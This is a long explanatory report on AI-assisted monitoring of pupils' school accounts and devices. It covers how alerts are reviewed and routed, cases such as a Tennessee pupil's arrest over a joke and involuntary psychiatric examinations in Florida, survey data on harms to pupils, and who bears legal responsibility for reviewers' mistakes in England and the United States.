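Even if someone answers, they may not be able to help. To protect privacy, Linewize's reviewers give only the pupil's username, so the person who answers must be able to look up from home the pupil's name, address and parents. An assistant principal without that access might learn that "jsmith27" is in danger but not know where to send help. Police acting as a back-up need the same information, so a school has to decide in advance how officers will get pupils' home addresses.

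Gaggle lets anyone with the link open the screenshots in an alert without logging in, because emergency contacts often read alerts on their phones late at night. After reporters in Vancouver, Washington, found that they could open screenshots of students' writing, Gaggle limited this access to 72 hours. That reduces the privacy risk, but anyone who gets the link within that time can still see the screenshots.

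Linewize tells schools that every alerting profile needs 24-hour cover, and suggests splitting the hours among staff or setting up an on-call rota. A school that can't manage this can pause Monitor, but then the software captures nothing. In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), 27% of teachers were unsure who received their school's alerts after school hours, 48% said a colleague did, and 21% said they did themselves.

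In the same survey, 23% said that after-hours alerts went to someone in public safety, such as the local police or immigration enforcement, down from 32% a year earlier. Police who receive an alert directly may act before the school or family has a chance to explain it. According to LAist, a Los Angeles news site, one parent told the Center that police were contacted about something on her child's device before she was, and that her son was then questioned.

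### A joke in Tennessee

In Batavia, staff decide whether to involve the police in an alert. Tennessee took much of that decision away from schools after a shooting at a private school in Nashville killed six people in 2023. A new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Ballard (2023) told school directors in *Reminder of New Zero Tolerance Offense*, a memo from the state's education department, that from 1 July such a threat also carried a mandatory expulsion for one calendar year, which a director could modify case by case. Mass violence meant any act that a reasonable person would conclude could kill or seriously injure two or more people. The definitions covered group chats and did not specify whether the threat had to be credible.

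Seven weeks later, on 22 August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School was chatting with friends through her school email account. They teased her about her complexion and called her Mexican, which she is not. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." The school used Gaggle, and the message set off an alert.

Police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother, Lesley Mathis, said her daughter was interrogated, strip-searched and held overnight in a cell. The family says in its lawsuit that her parents could not speak to her until the next day. Lurye reports that a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

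Mathis called the comment "wrong" and "stupid", but blamed technology that picks out words regardless of context. Gaggle says its staff review everything before it reaches a district, so the fault may not lie only with the software. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reports that Mathis later obtained the full transcript, which showed the teasing. It isn't clear from the public accounts how much of the chat a reviewer or the school had read before the arrest.

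Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school system had not used the product as intended, to find early warning signs and step in before a problem reached the police. "I wish that was treated as a teachable moment," he said. But the school board argued in court that state law required it to suspend the girl and call the police whether or not she was serious. If the board was right, staff would have had to call the police once they read the alert as a threat of mass violence, whatever severity tier Gaggle had given it.

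A federal judge, Aleta Trauger, wrote that the board's reading of the law "leads to absurdity", and that the analysis should account for how implausible it was that a middle school student would kill all Mexicans. According to ProPublica, she allowed the lawsuit by the girl's family and another family to continue in November 2024, finding it plausible that the board had violated the students' due process rights by suspending them.

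In 2024, Tennessee made threats of mass violence at school a felony, though it later softened the law. After the 2024 change, police in Hamilton County arrested children even though school officials had labelled most of the incidents "low level" with "no evidence of motive". The cases ProPublica describes there began with things children said aloud, but they show that a low rating can matter little once the police are involved.

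In April 2026, legislators voted to require schools to report only credible threats, starting on 1 July 2026. A credible threat is one that causes another person to reasonably expect an act of mass violence, according to a summary by FastDemocracy, a service that tracks legislation. Under that rule, staff at Fairview could have read the whole chat, decided that nobody would reasonably expect an attack, and dealt with the joke themselves.

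Even under the new rule, some administrators may keep reporting doubtful cases out of caution, because they could previously face a misdemeanour charge for failing to report a threat. ProPublica notes that Tennessee law still doesn't require the police to consider whether a threat is credible before they arrest or charge a child. Georgia and New Mexico have also passed laws with harsher punishments for school threats, so the same alert may have very different consequences from state to state.

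### Psychiatric examinations in Polk County

An alert about suicide can also lead to compulsory intervention. Florida's Baker Act allows authorities to require a mental health evaluation against a person's will if the person poses a risk to themselves or others. Lurye reports that officers in Polk County, where the school district has over 100,000 students, told public school board meetings that Gaggle had sent the district's safety program almost 500 alerts in four years. They said these alerts had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases under the Act.

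That is about one alert in seven, but probably not one in seven of everything Gaggle sent. Polk's nearly 500 alerts over four years average about 125 a year, while nearly 2,200 students had an alert in a single year in Vancouver, a district about a fifth of the size. The Polk figure may include only alerts serious enough to reach the safety program. If so, the share of all Gaggle alerts that ended in an examination would be much lower.

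Some of the students in these 72 cases may have been close to suicide without anyone else knowing. Others may have been frightened by a forced examination when a talk with a counsellor and a call home would have been enough. Sam Boyd, an attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, said that a very high number of children remember involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. To judge the Polk cases, we would need to know how many students the examining clinicians thought were in danger, and how the students were doing some months later. The district did not comment to Lurye.

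### Pupils reached in time

Many school staff believe that alerts have saved lives, and some of their accounts are hard to dismiss. In Vancouver, Gaggle alerted staff after one student threatened suicide in an email to someone who didn't return their feelings, and after another asked a search engine, "Why does my boyfriend hit me?" Neither student had written to staff, so the school might not have found out otherwise.

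Susan Enfield, the former superintendent of the Highline district near Seattle, described a middle school student who may have been a trafficking victim. Knowing that a staff member was reading what Gaggle picked up, the student used Gaggle to communicate. Enfield called this "that student's way of asking for help". The case is unusual because students who know they are being watched more often keep quiet. Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma, said that after finding out about Gaggle she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period.

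Officials in Lawrence, Kansas, say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. This is plausible, since they judged about a third of more than 1,200 alerts to be real concerns. Board member Anne Costello defended the system, saying "sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good".

After an alert, a district can check whether a parent, friend or counsellor already knew about the problem, how soon an adult spoke to the student, and whether the student then got any help. Nobody can check whether a particular student would have died without the alert. An alert about someone who was already seeing the school counsellor every week may still be useful, but it adds less than one about a student nobody was worried about. A district that recorded these details for every alert could say how many students it had found through monitoring alone. Bryan and Lurye report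 that school officials don't track measures of how well the technology works.

### What students and teachers report

The Center for Democracy & Technology surveys national samples of students and teachers about the consequences of monitoring. The table shows the responses of those who said their school monitored students. Students answered about themselves or another student at their school.

| What happened to a student because of monitoring | Students, 2022–23 | Students, 2023–24 | Teachers, 2022–23 | Teachers, 2023–24 |
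|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got in trouble for something they did online | 42% | 45% | 52% | 49% |
| Got in trouble for how they reacted when confronted | 33% | 29% | 38% | 29% |
| Heard from the police | 26% | 20% | 38% | 24% |
| Had their LGBTQ+ identity revealed without consent | 19% | 12% | 13% | 7% |

The Center for Democracy & Technology found in its latest survey, which covers 2024–25, that these consequences had "largely stabilized or slightly decreased". Its report also lists contact from immigration enforcement among them. Police contact has clearly fallen over the longer term. In 2021–22, 44% of teachers at schools with monitoring knew of a case of police contact.

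These percentages measure how many respondents know of a case, not how many students were involved. If officers speak to one student in a school of 1,000 and everyone hears about it, all 1,000 could truthfully answer yes, so the 20% for police contact doesn't mean that police contacted one student in five. The Center also counts school resource officers as police, so some of the contact may have been a supportive conversation. The survey can show that such cases are widely known and that fewer people now say they know of one.

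Some groups report more harm than others. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Out of Step* (2024), 18% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had revealed their own or another student's identity, compared with 10% of other students. They were also more likely to know of a student who had got in trouble (55% against 41%). These differences may arise because monitoring affects LGBTQ+ students more, or because they have more LGBTQ+ friends and so hear of more cases. Among students with a disability plan, 33% reported trouble over a reaction to being confronted, compared with 27% of those without one. A school can reduce this kind of trouble without changing the software, for instance by having someone the student trusts discuss the alert with them in private.

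The screenshots released in Vancouver may have revealed the sexuality or gender identity of at least six students to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Most staff there had found Gaggle helpful in a pilot, but in 2023 the board voted to stop using it, partly because of the risk of outing students. Staff who need to tell parents about self-harm can often do so without showing them the message. This may be harder if the parents ask to see the alert, or if there is conflict at home about the student's sexuality.

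### Staff time

Lightspeed's chief of staff, Amy Bennett, says its software helps understaffed schools be "proactive rather than punitive". The software may help them notice problems earlier, but every alert that needs a response adds to the work of the same staff.

Owasso Public Schools in Oklahoma received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24, including 281 about suicide and 168 about harassment. If staff spent two hours on each suicide alert, to talk to the student, call the parents and write notes, and half an hour on each of the others, the total would be about 920 hours, or just over 5 hours on each of 180 school days. That is most of one person's working day, not counting any continuing support. These times are guesses, and a district can replace them with its own.

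Linewize suggests dividing alerts among staff, for example by sending a counsellor only alerts about students with surnames from A to L. This limits how many students' private messages each person can read. It doesn't reduce the total work, and someone else has to cover that counsellor's alerts when they are ill.

More staff time won't help if the school doesn't take the problem seriously. Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student at Owasso High School, died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying. A federal investigation found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment, so a lack of information wasn't the problem in those cases. Russell Thornton, the district's technology director, was asked why bullying remained a problem despite the monitoring, and he said that one tool would not solve it.

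### Does the outcome reach the reviewers?

The school often learns things the reviewer could not, for example that a threat was a film quotation or that a pupil who made a vague remark had a suicide plan. Reviewers would judge alerts better if they heard about these findings, but schools and providers seem to have few routine ways to pass them on.

Schools can report false alarms to Smoothwall through a form. Smoothwall then either updates the software or advises the school to add an exclusion, so that the same thing no longer sets off an alert. An exclusion is quick, but it can hide real concerns. If a school excludes a website about weapons because a history class uses it, the DSL may not hear about a pupil who visits it for another reason.

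In Batavia, staff close each alert when they finish with it, which, according to the procedure, "ensures accurate delivery of future notifications". The procedure doesn't include telling Lightspeed whether the specialist's rating was right. Gaggle trains its software on its reviewers' labels, so the software may learn a reviewer's mistake if the school doesn't correct it.

Because schools rarely learn of missed cases, they will mostly report false alarms, and reviewers who hear only about those will probably start to pass on too few items. To balance this, a school could send the provider a short outcome code for every alert, without the pupil's name, and report any case in which a pupil came to harm without an alert. The provider could then search the material it had captured to find out whether the software or a reviewer had missed the case. Gaggle deletes this material after 30 days, so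 the school would have to report the case before then.

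## Who answers for mistakes when review is outsourced?

Suppose one reviewer dismisses a message from a girl who harms herself that night, and another forwards a boy's joke to his school, which suspends him. Both families will probably blame the school first. In England and the United States, legal responsibility also falls mainly on the school, even though it didn't choose the reviewers and never saw the girl's message.

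| | Missed case | Harmful false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Could lose the job or contract, but usually has no professional licence at stake | The same |
| Provider | Answers to the school under their contract | The same, but can argue that the school decided what to do |
| School | Responsible for safeguarding in England, but often immune from claims for damages in the United States | The likeliest defendant, because its staff questioned, suspended or reported the pupil |
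| Regulator | Can examine the school's safeguarding in England, but doesn't check reviewers' decisions | Can act on misuse of the pupil's data, but doesn't rule on the severity tier |

### England: governors and the DSL

*Keeping children safe in education* makes governing bodies responsible for having appropriate monitoring and for reviewing how well it works. The Department for Education's filtering and monitoring standards also give governors overall strategic responsibility. The designated safeguarding lead (DSL) has lead responsibility for safeguarding, which includes understanding the monitoring system. Deputies can do some of the DSL's work, but the guidance says the DSL should not delegate the lead responsibility.

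A school that buys a managed service still answers for mistakes. According to *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools*, responsibility should lie with the school's leaders, governors and designated safeguarding lead (DSL) because monitoring supports the school's own safeguarding. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, inspects schools, not the companies that monitor for them.

The UK Safer Internet Centre expects schools to check their monitoring at least once a year, and also after incidents and significant changes. They should record the device, user and location they tested, and the result. A designated safeguarding lead might type an obviously alarming phrase on a library computer and wait for the alert. This would show that the software is running and alerts reach the right people, but it would be a poor test of the reviewers, since almost anyone would escalate such a phrase.

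No English court seems to have decided who is liable when an outside reviewer misses a warning. The nearest precedent is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that a school can owe its pupils a duty that it can't pass on to a contractor. This applies when the pupil is in the school's care and the contractor is carrying out a function the school had taken on.

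Reviewing what pupils type during lessons might fit that description. A message written at home on a Saturday night is a harder case, because the pupil isn't in the school's care, although the school has chosen to monitor the laptop at that hour.

### Companies rate themselves

To help schools compare products, the UK Safer Internet Centre publishes the *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* checklist, which monitoring companies complete about their own services. A company marks an item green if it can confirm that its service fully meets it, and amber if it can't. The answers can reveal real weaknesses. In March 2026, for example, Smoothwall rated its Monitor service amber on harmful images because it does not match pictures on the device against known ones.

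A Smoothwall vice-president signed the form, confirming that competent people had completed it fully and accurately. The company also promised to update its answers promptly if the service changed. Nobody has to test the answers unless the Centre asks for independent verification, in which case the company must pay for the verification or withdraw the form.

Schools can still compare each answer with the question. One question is whether the system logs every change, so that no individual can alter it alone. Smoothwall replied that users can't delete alerts or do anything in the interface "that would cause concern", and that it audits the adding and removing of users. It did not mention logging changes to a school's alert levels or to a reviewer's decisions.

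Companies are also asked on the form to confirm that nobody at the school can turn off monitoring for illegal content. Smoothwall answered that a pause needed its approval, but since September 2026 school administrators with the right role have been able to schedule one themselves. Unless Smoothwall has updated the form since March, a school that relies on it will be wrong about who can pause the monitoring.

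The checklist covers the review team in a separate box with no colour rating, so a company could get green on every rated item even if its reviewers had little or no training. The checklist has no question about how often reviewers make mistakes.

### Who controls the data

Under the UK GDPR, the UK's data protection law, the school is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. The monitoring company is normally its processor, which handles the data on the school's behalf. Their contract must limit the company to the school's instructions, require confidentiality and security, and let the school audit the company's compliance. The company also needs the school's authorisation before it brings in another company to process the data.

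A provider that uses pupils' messages for its own purposes becomes the controller for that use and has to justify it separately. Smoothwall and Gaggle both train their software on items their reviewers have judged. Smoothwall says it anonymises the data first, and data protection law doesn't cover data that nobody can link to a person. A school should ask how Smoothwall does this, because removing the account name isn't enough if the message itself identifies the pupil.

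A data protection impact assessment sets out a system's risks and how the organisation will reduce them. *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* says only that schools "should consider" one, but the law requires one whenever the processing is likely to create a high risk to people. Recording what children type at all hours, including words they delete, very probably meets that test. The assessment should cover the reviewers as well as the software, including what happens if a reviewer recognises a child or an alert reveals a pupil's sexuality.

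Data protection law deals better with mishandled data than with poor judgement. If a reviewer saves a pupil's photograph, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, can investigate, and the pupil may be able to claim compensation. But a reviewer who follows every instruction and mistakes a suicidal message for a song lyric may not have broken data protection law. The family would probably have to sue for negligence.

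### The "school official" exception in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires a parent's consent before a school discloses personal information from a student's education records. Monitoring companies usually rely on an exception for "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest. An outside company can count as a school official if it meets these conditions:

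- It does work that the school would otherwise give to its own employees.
- It is under the school's direct control in how it uses and maintains the records.
- It uses the information only for the agreed purpose and doesn't pass it on without permission.

The school must also explain in its annual notice to parents whom it treats as a school official.

The direct-control condition applies to the records, not to the reviewers' judgement. A contract can meet it by setting out what the company may do with the data and when it must delete them. The school doesn't have to supervise the reviewers or approve their training. It may not even know how they decide. *AI Goes to School* (Krent, Etchingham and colleagues, 2019) points out that usually only the company knows what a message must contain to become an alert.

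Krent and colleagues advise schools to treat these companies as independent contractors. An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence, but much less often for a contractor's. A district can follow this advice and still comply with FERPA by controlling the data closely and staying out of the review process. The advice makes legal sense, but it gives the district a reason not to supervise the reviewers its students depend on.

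Students can't sue under FERPA, as the US Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002). They or their parents can complain to the Department of Education, which can withhold federal money from a school. If a company improperly passes on a school's records, the department can also bar it from receiving that school's records for at least five years. Neither penalty is aimed at a reviewer who makes an honest mistake.

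### When no alert came

American schools are hard to sue over a missed case. The Constitution doesn't generally require the state to protect someone from private violence unless it has the person in custody or helped create the danger. Krent and colleagues cite appeals court decisions holding that attending school doesn't count as custody. State immunity laws also block many ordinary negligence claims.

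A school is more exposed to liability if it receives an alert and ignores it. Immunity often covers decisions that call for judgement but not "ministerial" tasks, which an official simply has to carry out. Krent and colleagues argue that courts will probably treat acting on a specific alert as ministerial. They also think a school could be liable if monitoring led parents to take fewer precautions and the school failed to warn them of a danger it should have known about. If monitoring became cheap and effective enough, courts might find a school negligent for not using it.

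If they are right, a reviewer's mistake can protect the school, because when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, the school has no alert to ignore. Putting a serious message in too low a tier may have a similar effect. Under Batavia's proposed procedure, for example, a family might struggle to show that staff who ignored a medium alert had failed to carry out a fixed duty.

Few cases test these predictions. Court News Ohio's *Eighth District* describes a father's lawsuit over the suicide of his 11-year-old son in 2022. He said the boy had watched harmful videos on a device from the Cleveland school district, which had promised to filter such content. Ohio allows some claims over physical defects on school property, but in 2025 an appeals court ruled that a filter's failure was not a physical defect. It also found that the lawsuit didn't qualify as such a claim because the boy's injury happened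 at home.

The Cleveland case was about filtering, but the same reasoning would probably defeat a claim over a missed alert. A reviewer's poor judgement is even less like a physical defect than a filtering failure is, and pupils write many of their most worrying messages at home.

Families can also sue the provider. In *Silagyi v. Independent School District No. 12*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, the administrators of a dead student's estate sued Gaggle, along with Edmond Public Schools and others. The court's June 2023 order dealt with a motion by the school district's side, so it gives little guidance on what a monitoring company owes a student.

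### When the alert was wrong

After a false alarm, the family can point to something the school did. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, an opinion column (Dunn, 2026), describes a student at Marana High School in Arizona who was at home drafting an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed and deleted several jokes, the last of which was a threat to shoot up the school unless his grade improved. He read that one aloud to his mother and never sent or saved it. The principal called within an hour, and the school suspended him even though his mother explained the joke and he had a clean disciplinary record.

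The family's appeals failed, and they sued. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025), which the digital rights organisation filed in support of the family, lists the district and five individuals as defendants. The district used products from Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly, but the family did not sue any of these companies. The case was in federal court in October 2025 and before a state trial court by September 2026.

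The main legal question is how far a school's authority extends. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B. L.* (2021), the Supreme Court limited schools' power to punish students for what they say off campus. EFF argues that writing on a school laptop or account shouldn't automatically count as speech on campus. Otherwise, schools could discipline students for what they write at home on a school account.

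Both the provider and the school contributed to the harm. The software captured words that the boy had chosen not to send, and no remote reviewer could have known that he had just read them to his mother. The school learned this from her and suspended him anyway. Gaggle likewise blamed the school system after the Tennessee arrest. Blaming the school is less convincing if a reviewer has rated the message too high, because a principal may reasonably trust a warning from someone the company calls an expert.

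Suing the provider directly can fail before a court considers whether the company did anything wrong. A parent in Saint Paul, Minnesota, brought a proposed class action against Securly on behalf of her child, a middle school student, and others. In *Hunter v. Securly, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed the case for lack of standing, meaning that the plaintiff hadn't shown the kind of injury required to sue in federal court. The judge didn't decide whether the complaint stated a valid claim.

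### What the contract can recover

Whether a school that has to pay damages can recover the money from its provider depends on their contract. Software companies often exclude liability for indirect losses and cap the rest, for example at one year's fees. The school district in Vancouver, Washington, pays Gaggle about $109,000 a year. If its contract capped liability at one year's fees, the district could recover no more than that, even if a court ordered it to pay a family millions. The actual contract may have a different cap or none.

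A district could ask the provider for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the district's losses from claims that arise from a reviewer's negligence. The provider would probably raise its price or refuse, since one claim over a pupil's suicide could cost more than it earns from a small district in decades. Even a generous indemnity protects the district's budget but doesn't give the pupil a right to compensation.

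### The Lawrence lawsuit

The lawsuit in Lawrence, Kansas, is about whether a district may scan every student's work at all. Nine current and former students, several of them student journalists, sued the school district in federal court in August 2025. They argue that searching all students' files without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing violates the Fourth Amendment, and that removing artwork and interfering with student newspapers violates the First Amendment.

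The students suing the district also allege that Gaggle often intercepted emails about mental health before they reached teachers, counsellors or parents, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance* (2025). If so, software the district bought to find students in distress was also blocking their requests for help. The students asked for damages and an order to stop the district from using Gaggle.

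The students had been objecting for more than a year. In April 2024, administrators agreed to exempt student journalists from the monitoring, but the plaintiffs say the district never honoured the exemption, according to Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026), written for the Student Press Law Center. On 31 May, the students' lawyer demanded that the district stop. LHS Budget's *Victory court notes journalism advisers legal protections* (2025) reports that the district refused and that the school board voted on 8 July to renew Gaggle's contract.

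After the students sued, the district argued that it had stopped using Gaggle, so the court should dismiss many of their claims. Its lawyers did not mention that the district had switched to ManagedMethods until reporters asked, according to The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit*. The school board had not voted on the change, though its president said the board had received updates.

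Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected the district's argument in April 2026. She wrote that, apart from changing supplier, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior". The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that she also removed the school board and two administrators from the case, leaving the district as the only defendant.

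When the district changed suppliers, its own team also replaced Gaggle's staff in reviewing alerts. The judge did not consider this enough to end the case. Bringing review in-house may improve a district's decisions, but the district will still face the same constitutional challenge if it keeps scanning everyone's files.

Vratil also dismissed the graduates' requests for an injunction because the district no longer monitored them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026). The trial will start about 17 months after the students sued. A student who sues in the last year of school will therefore probably graduate before winning an order to stop the monitoring, though a claim for damages can continue.

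### The order to pay $113,000

On 30 October 2025, students asked the Lawrence district for records about its switch to ManagedMethods. They wanted contracts, costs and internal communications, as well as records of how the district had handled data when it stopped using Gaggle. The district said the requests could involve about 10,000 documents and cost almost $13,000 to process.

Vratil ruled in April 2026 that the district had violated the Kansas Open Records Act by not responding properly in time. The superintendent, Jeanice Swift, testified that the district was worried about student privacy, the unusual size of the requests and their effect on the lawsuit. The law already allowed the district to remove sensitive details or explain why a request was too burdensome. In June, the judge found that the district had not acted in good faith. She called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing",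 according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026).

On 27 July, she ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 towards the students' legal fees and costs, almost nine times what it had said it would cost to process the records. The court still has to decide whether the monitoring was illegal. The jury trial is due to start on 4 January 2027 and last eight to ten days.

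The district has made less progress on its own rules. The school board agreed to create an AI committee, but more than two years later, in October 2026, it ended the committee after four meetings. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district's AI committee disbanded with no specific policy recommendations* (2026) reports that the committee had no chance to recommend specific policies.

### The documents exposed in Vancouver

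In Vancouver, the district and Gaggle were both partly responsible for exposing students' private writing. The district accidentally released nearly 3,500 unredacted documents, and reporters could open the screenshots linked in them because Gaggle didn't require a password.

FERPA puts most of the responsibility on the district, which released the records and was supposed to have direct control over how Gaggle maintained them. But a district can't easily supervise a design choice it doesn't know about. A contract could go further than the 72-hour limit Gaggle later put on these links by requiring a one-time code, sent to the emergency contact's phone, to open each screenshot. That would take the contact a few extra seconds and make a leaked link useless to most other people.

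### What lawmakers and regulators have done

In March 2022, US Senators Elizabeth Warren and Edward Markey published *Constant Surveillance*, a report based partly on answers from Gaggle, Bark, GoGuardian and Securly. They warned that schools could use monitoring to discipline students and that it could bring more students into contact with the police. The companies had not checked whether their products flagged some groups of students more than others. The senators also found that schools and parents were not getting enough information about how the companies used the data.

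They asked the Department of Education to require districts to track how monitoring affected students from protected groups. They also wanted the Federal Communications Commission to clarify what the Children's Internet Protection Act requires. The Lawrence district says it uses monitoring software partly to comply with this law. The law calls for schools to monitor minors' online activities but states that it doesn't require them to track identifiable users.

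The report had no legal force, and the senators depended on what the companies chose to reveal. Gaggle's reply did not mention its contractors. A regulator with the power to demand documents could have found out how many contractors Gaggle used and how they were trained.

The high-risk education category in the European Union's AI Act doesn't seem to include software that looks for signs of suicide or violence in everyday messages. It covers AI that decides admissions, evaluates learning, assesses what level of education a person should receive, or detects cheating and other prohibited behaviour during tests.

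The AI Act also bans AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it does not apply to software that judges distress from the meaning of a pupil's words. It might apply to a product that analyses a pupil's typing rhythm. European data protection law applies to both kinds of product. The AI Act does not cover schools in Britain or the United States.

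### Gaps that a contract could narrow

Neither country seems to set a qualification standard for reviewers. England's guidance covers training for the DSL but not for the person who decides whether the DSL sees a flag, and the UK Safer Internet Centre sets no minimum for a provider's team. Companies can therefore set their own standards. The 74 found that Gaggle's standard for its contractors once consisted of a slideshow and a quiz.

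A school can set its own minimum standard for reviewers in the service agreement, the part of the contract that describes what the provider must deliver. It could require reviewers to be tested on realistic messages as well as complete a set number of training hours, and specify when they must consult someone with clinical or safeguarding experience. A single primary school may have to accept the provider's standard terms, but a large district or a group of schools buying together could negotiate.

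Schools also have no published error rates to compare, and the Lawrence district had no audit of its own. Under the 2026 edition of *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools*, schools should understand how to report false positives and false negatives to the provider. But the form that Smoothwall completed in March has no item about reporting them, and neither document includes a request for the number of mistakes.

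Gaggle's employed analysts already check other reviewers' work. Providers could work out their error rates if team leads checked a random sample of reviewed items, including dismissals, without seeing the original decisions. Team leads have a reason to be lenient about their own teams, so a clinician from outside the company should reread part of the sample. The agreement could then require the provider to report the results every term, along with the number of flags, dismissals and alerts in each tier.

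A school may not know who is reading its pupils' messages, as Gaggle's silence about its contractors shows. UK data protection law only partly solves this. A provider needs authorisation to bring in another company, but individual contractors who work under its direction may count as part of its own workforce. The contract could require the provider to say how it employs each group of reviewers and in which countries they work, and to tell the school before either changes.

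Pupils usually have no clear way to contest a severity rating. In Marana, the family could appeal against the suspension, but a pupil who isn't formally punished may have nothing to appeal against, even if a high rating stays on file.

American parents can ask to see their child's education records and to have anything inaccurate or misleading corrected. If the school refuses to make a correction, they can have a hearing. But this right isn't meant for challenging an opinion or a substantive decision, and a school could argue that a severity tier is one of these. Pupils in the UK have similar rights to see their personal data and correct mistakes. There too, an opinion isn't inaccurate just because the pupil disagrees with it.

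An old mistake could affect how a school sees a pupil later, especially if the software takes past flags into account, as Securly's Aware does. If a girl's song lyrics set off three alerts in the autumn, staff may take an ambiguous message in the spring more seriously than they should. When a school finds that an alert was false, it should correct the record, ask the provider to do the same, and let the pupil add an explanation. If the school has already told the police, it should send them the correction too.

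Records of dismissed flags are often too limited to show what went wrong. Gaggle deletes such material after 30 days, so if a pupil came to harm six weeks after a contractor dismissed a message, the family and the school might never find out that anyone had read it. Smoothwall keeps captures for longer, but not necessarily those its reviewers dismiss.

Keeping every dismissed message for longer would create another risk, because most of them are harmless and some are very private. An audit log could leave out the text and record when the message was flagged, how the software rated it, which reviewer dismissed it and why, and how long the review took. The provider could keep the full text of only a small random sample for re-review. The log would show, for example, that a reviewer dismissed a pupil's message after four seconds, but nobody could judge that decision unless the message was in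 the sample.

### Why schools still outsource

Despite these problems, many schools couldn't do the work themselves. A DSL who is available for 35 hours a week leaves 79% of the week's 168 hours uncovered. A school would need about four and a half full-time staff to keep one person on duty at all times, before allowing for holidays and illness. At the price Gaggle gave in 2021, a school of 1,000 students would typically have paid it less than $6,000 a year.

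A provider can also hire people with experience that few schools have, such as the former police crisis negotiator at Lightspeed. Its reviewers may see more suicidal messages in a month than a DSL sees in a career. They may also be more independent. If a pupil writes that a teacher is abusing them, school staff who know and like the teacher could find it hard to judge the message fairly. The reviewers' independence helps only if the school gives the provider a contact who is neither the accused teacher nor close to them.

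In-house review also has accountability problems, because a busy DSL can close an alert in a few seconds and may be the only person who ever checks that decision. A school could depend less on any one person by having an outside reviewer cover nights and holidays while letting its own staff see every flag, including those the reviewer dismissed. Lightspeed's default setting comes close to this but produces more false alarms.
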